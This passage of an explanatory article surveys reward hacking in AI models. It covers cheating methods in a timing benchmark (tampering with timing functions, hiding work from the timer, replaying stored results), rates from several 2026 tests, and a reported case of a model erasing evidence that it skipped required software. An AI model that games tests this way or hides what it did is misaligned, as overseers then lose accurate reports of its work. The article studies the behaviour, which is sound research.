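| Altered the functions that measure time | 3.3% |
| Did some of the work where the timer couldn't detect it | 2.5% |
| Stored a correct result and replayed it during timing | 1.6% |

These are practical versions of the shortcuts in the theoretical literature: approximation, tampering with the report, and reusing stored results. Only some of them skip the requested calculation. Code that hides its work from the timer still does the work, and the benchmark sometimes allows lower precision if the result is accurate enough. Replaying a stored result is the clearest case of replacing the calculation, and the evaluators made this harder by testing the code on several random inputs.

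### Rates in other 2026 tests

Other tests give very different figures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tools and opportunities to cheat, found exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none for Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, a related model, was 0.6%. R1-Zero differs from it mainly in having had further training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive and warns against combining rates from tests that offer different opportunities to cheat.

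*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty coding tasks in November, three times each, and found that more of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks. It also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problems that users of earlier ones had reported. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, or 20% when the prompt told the model not to cheat. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%.

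Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. This suggests that training can reduce substitution, though it hasn't removed it everywhere. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from METR's 2026 research in which an internal OpenAI model had instructions to use particular software. The model reached its result without that software and added code to erase the evidence.

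### Obedience and terminal goals

Such cases don't establish a model's ultimate goal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. METR points out that its tests don't reward models for high scores, so a model that cheats on them is probably repeating what worked in training. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR doesn't conclude from its 2026 findings that these agents have coherent long-term goals.

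A perfect record wouldn't show that a model has a trace goal either. The model may always run the requested program because its training rewarded obedience, in which case it would run a different program just as readily if asked. If the user cancelled the request halfway through the million steps, an obedient model would stop, whereas an agent with a trace goal would still want the other half to run. Tests that only score completed tasks don't reveal this difference.
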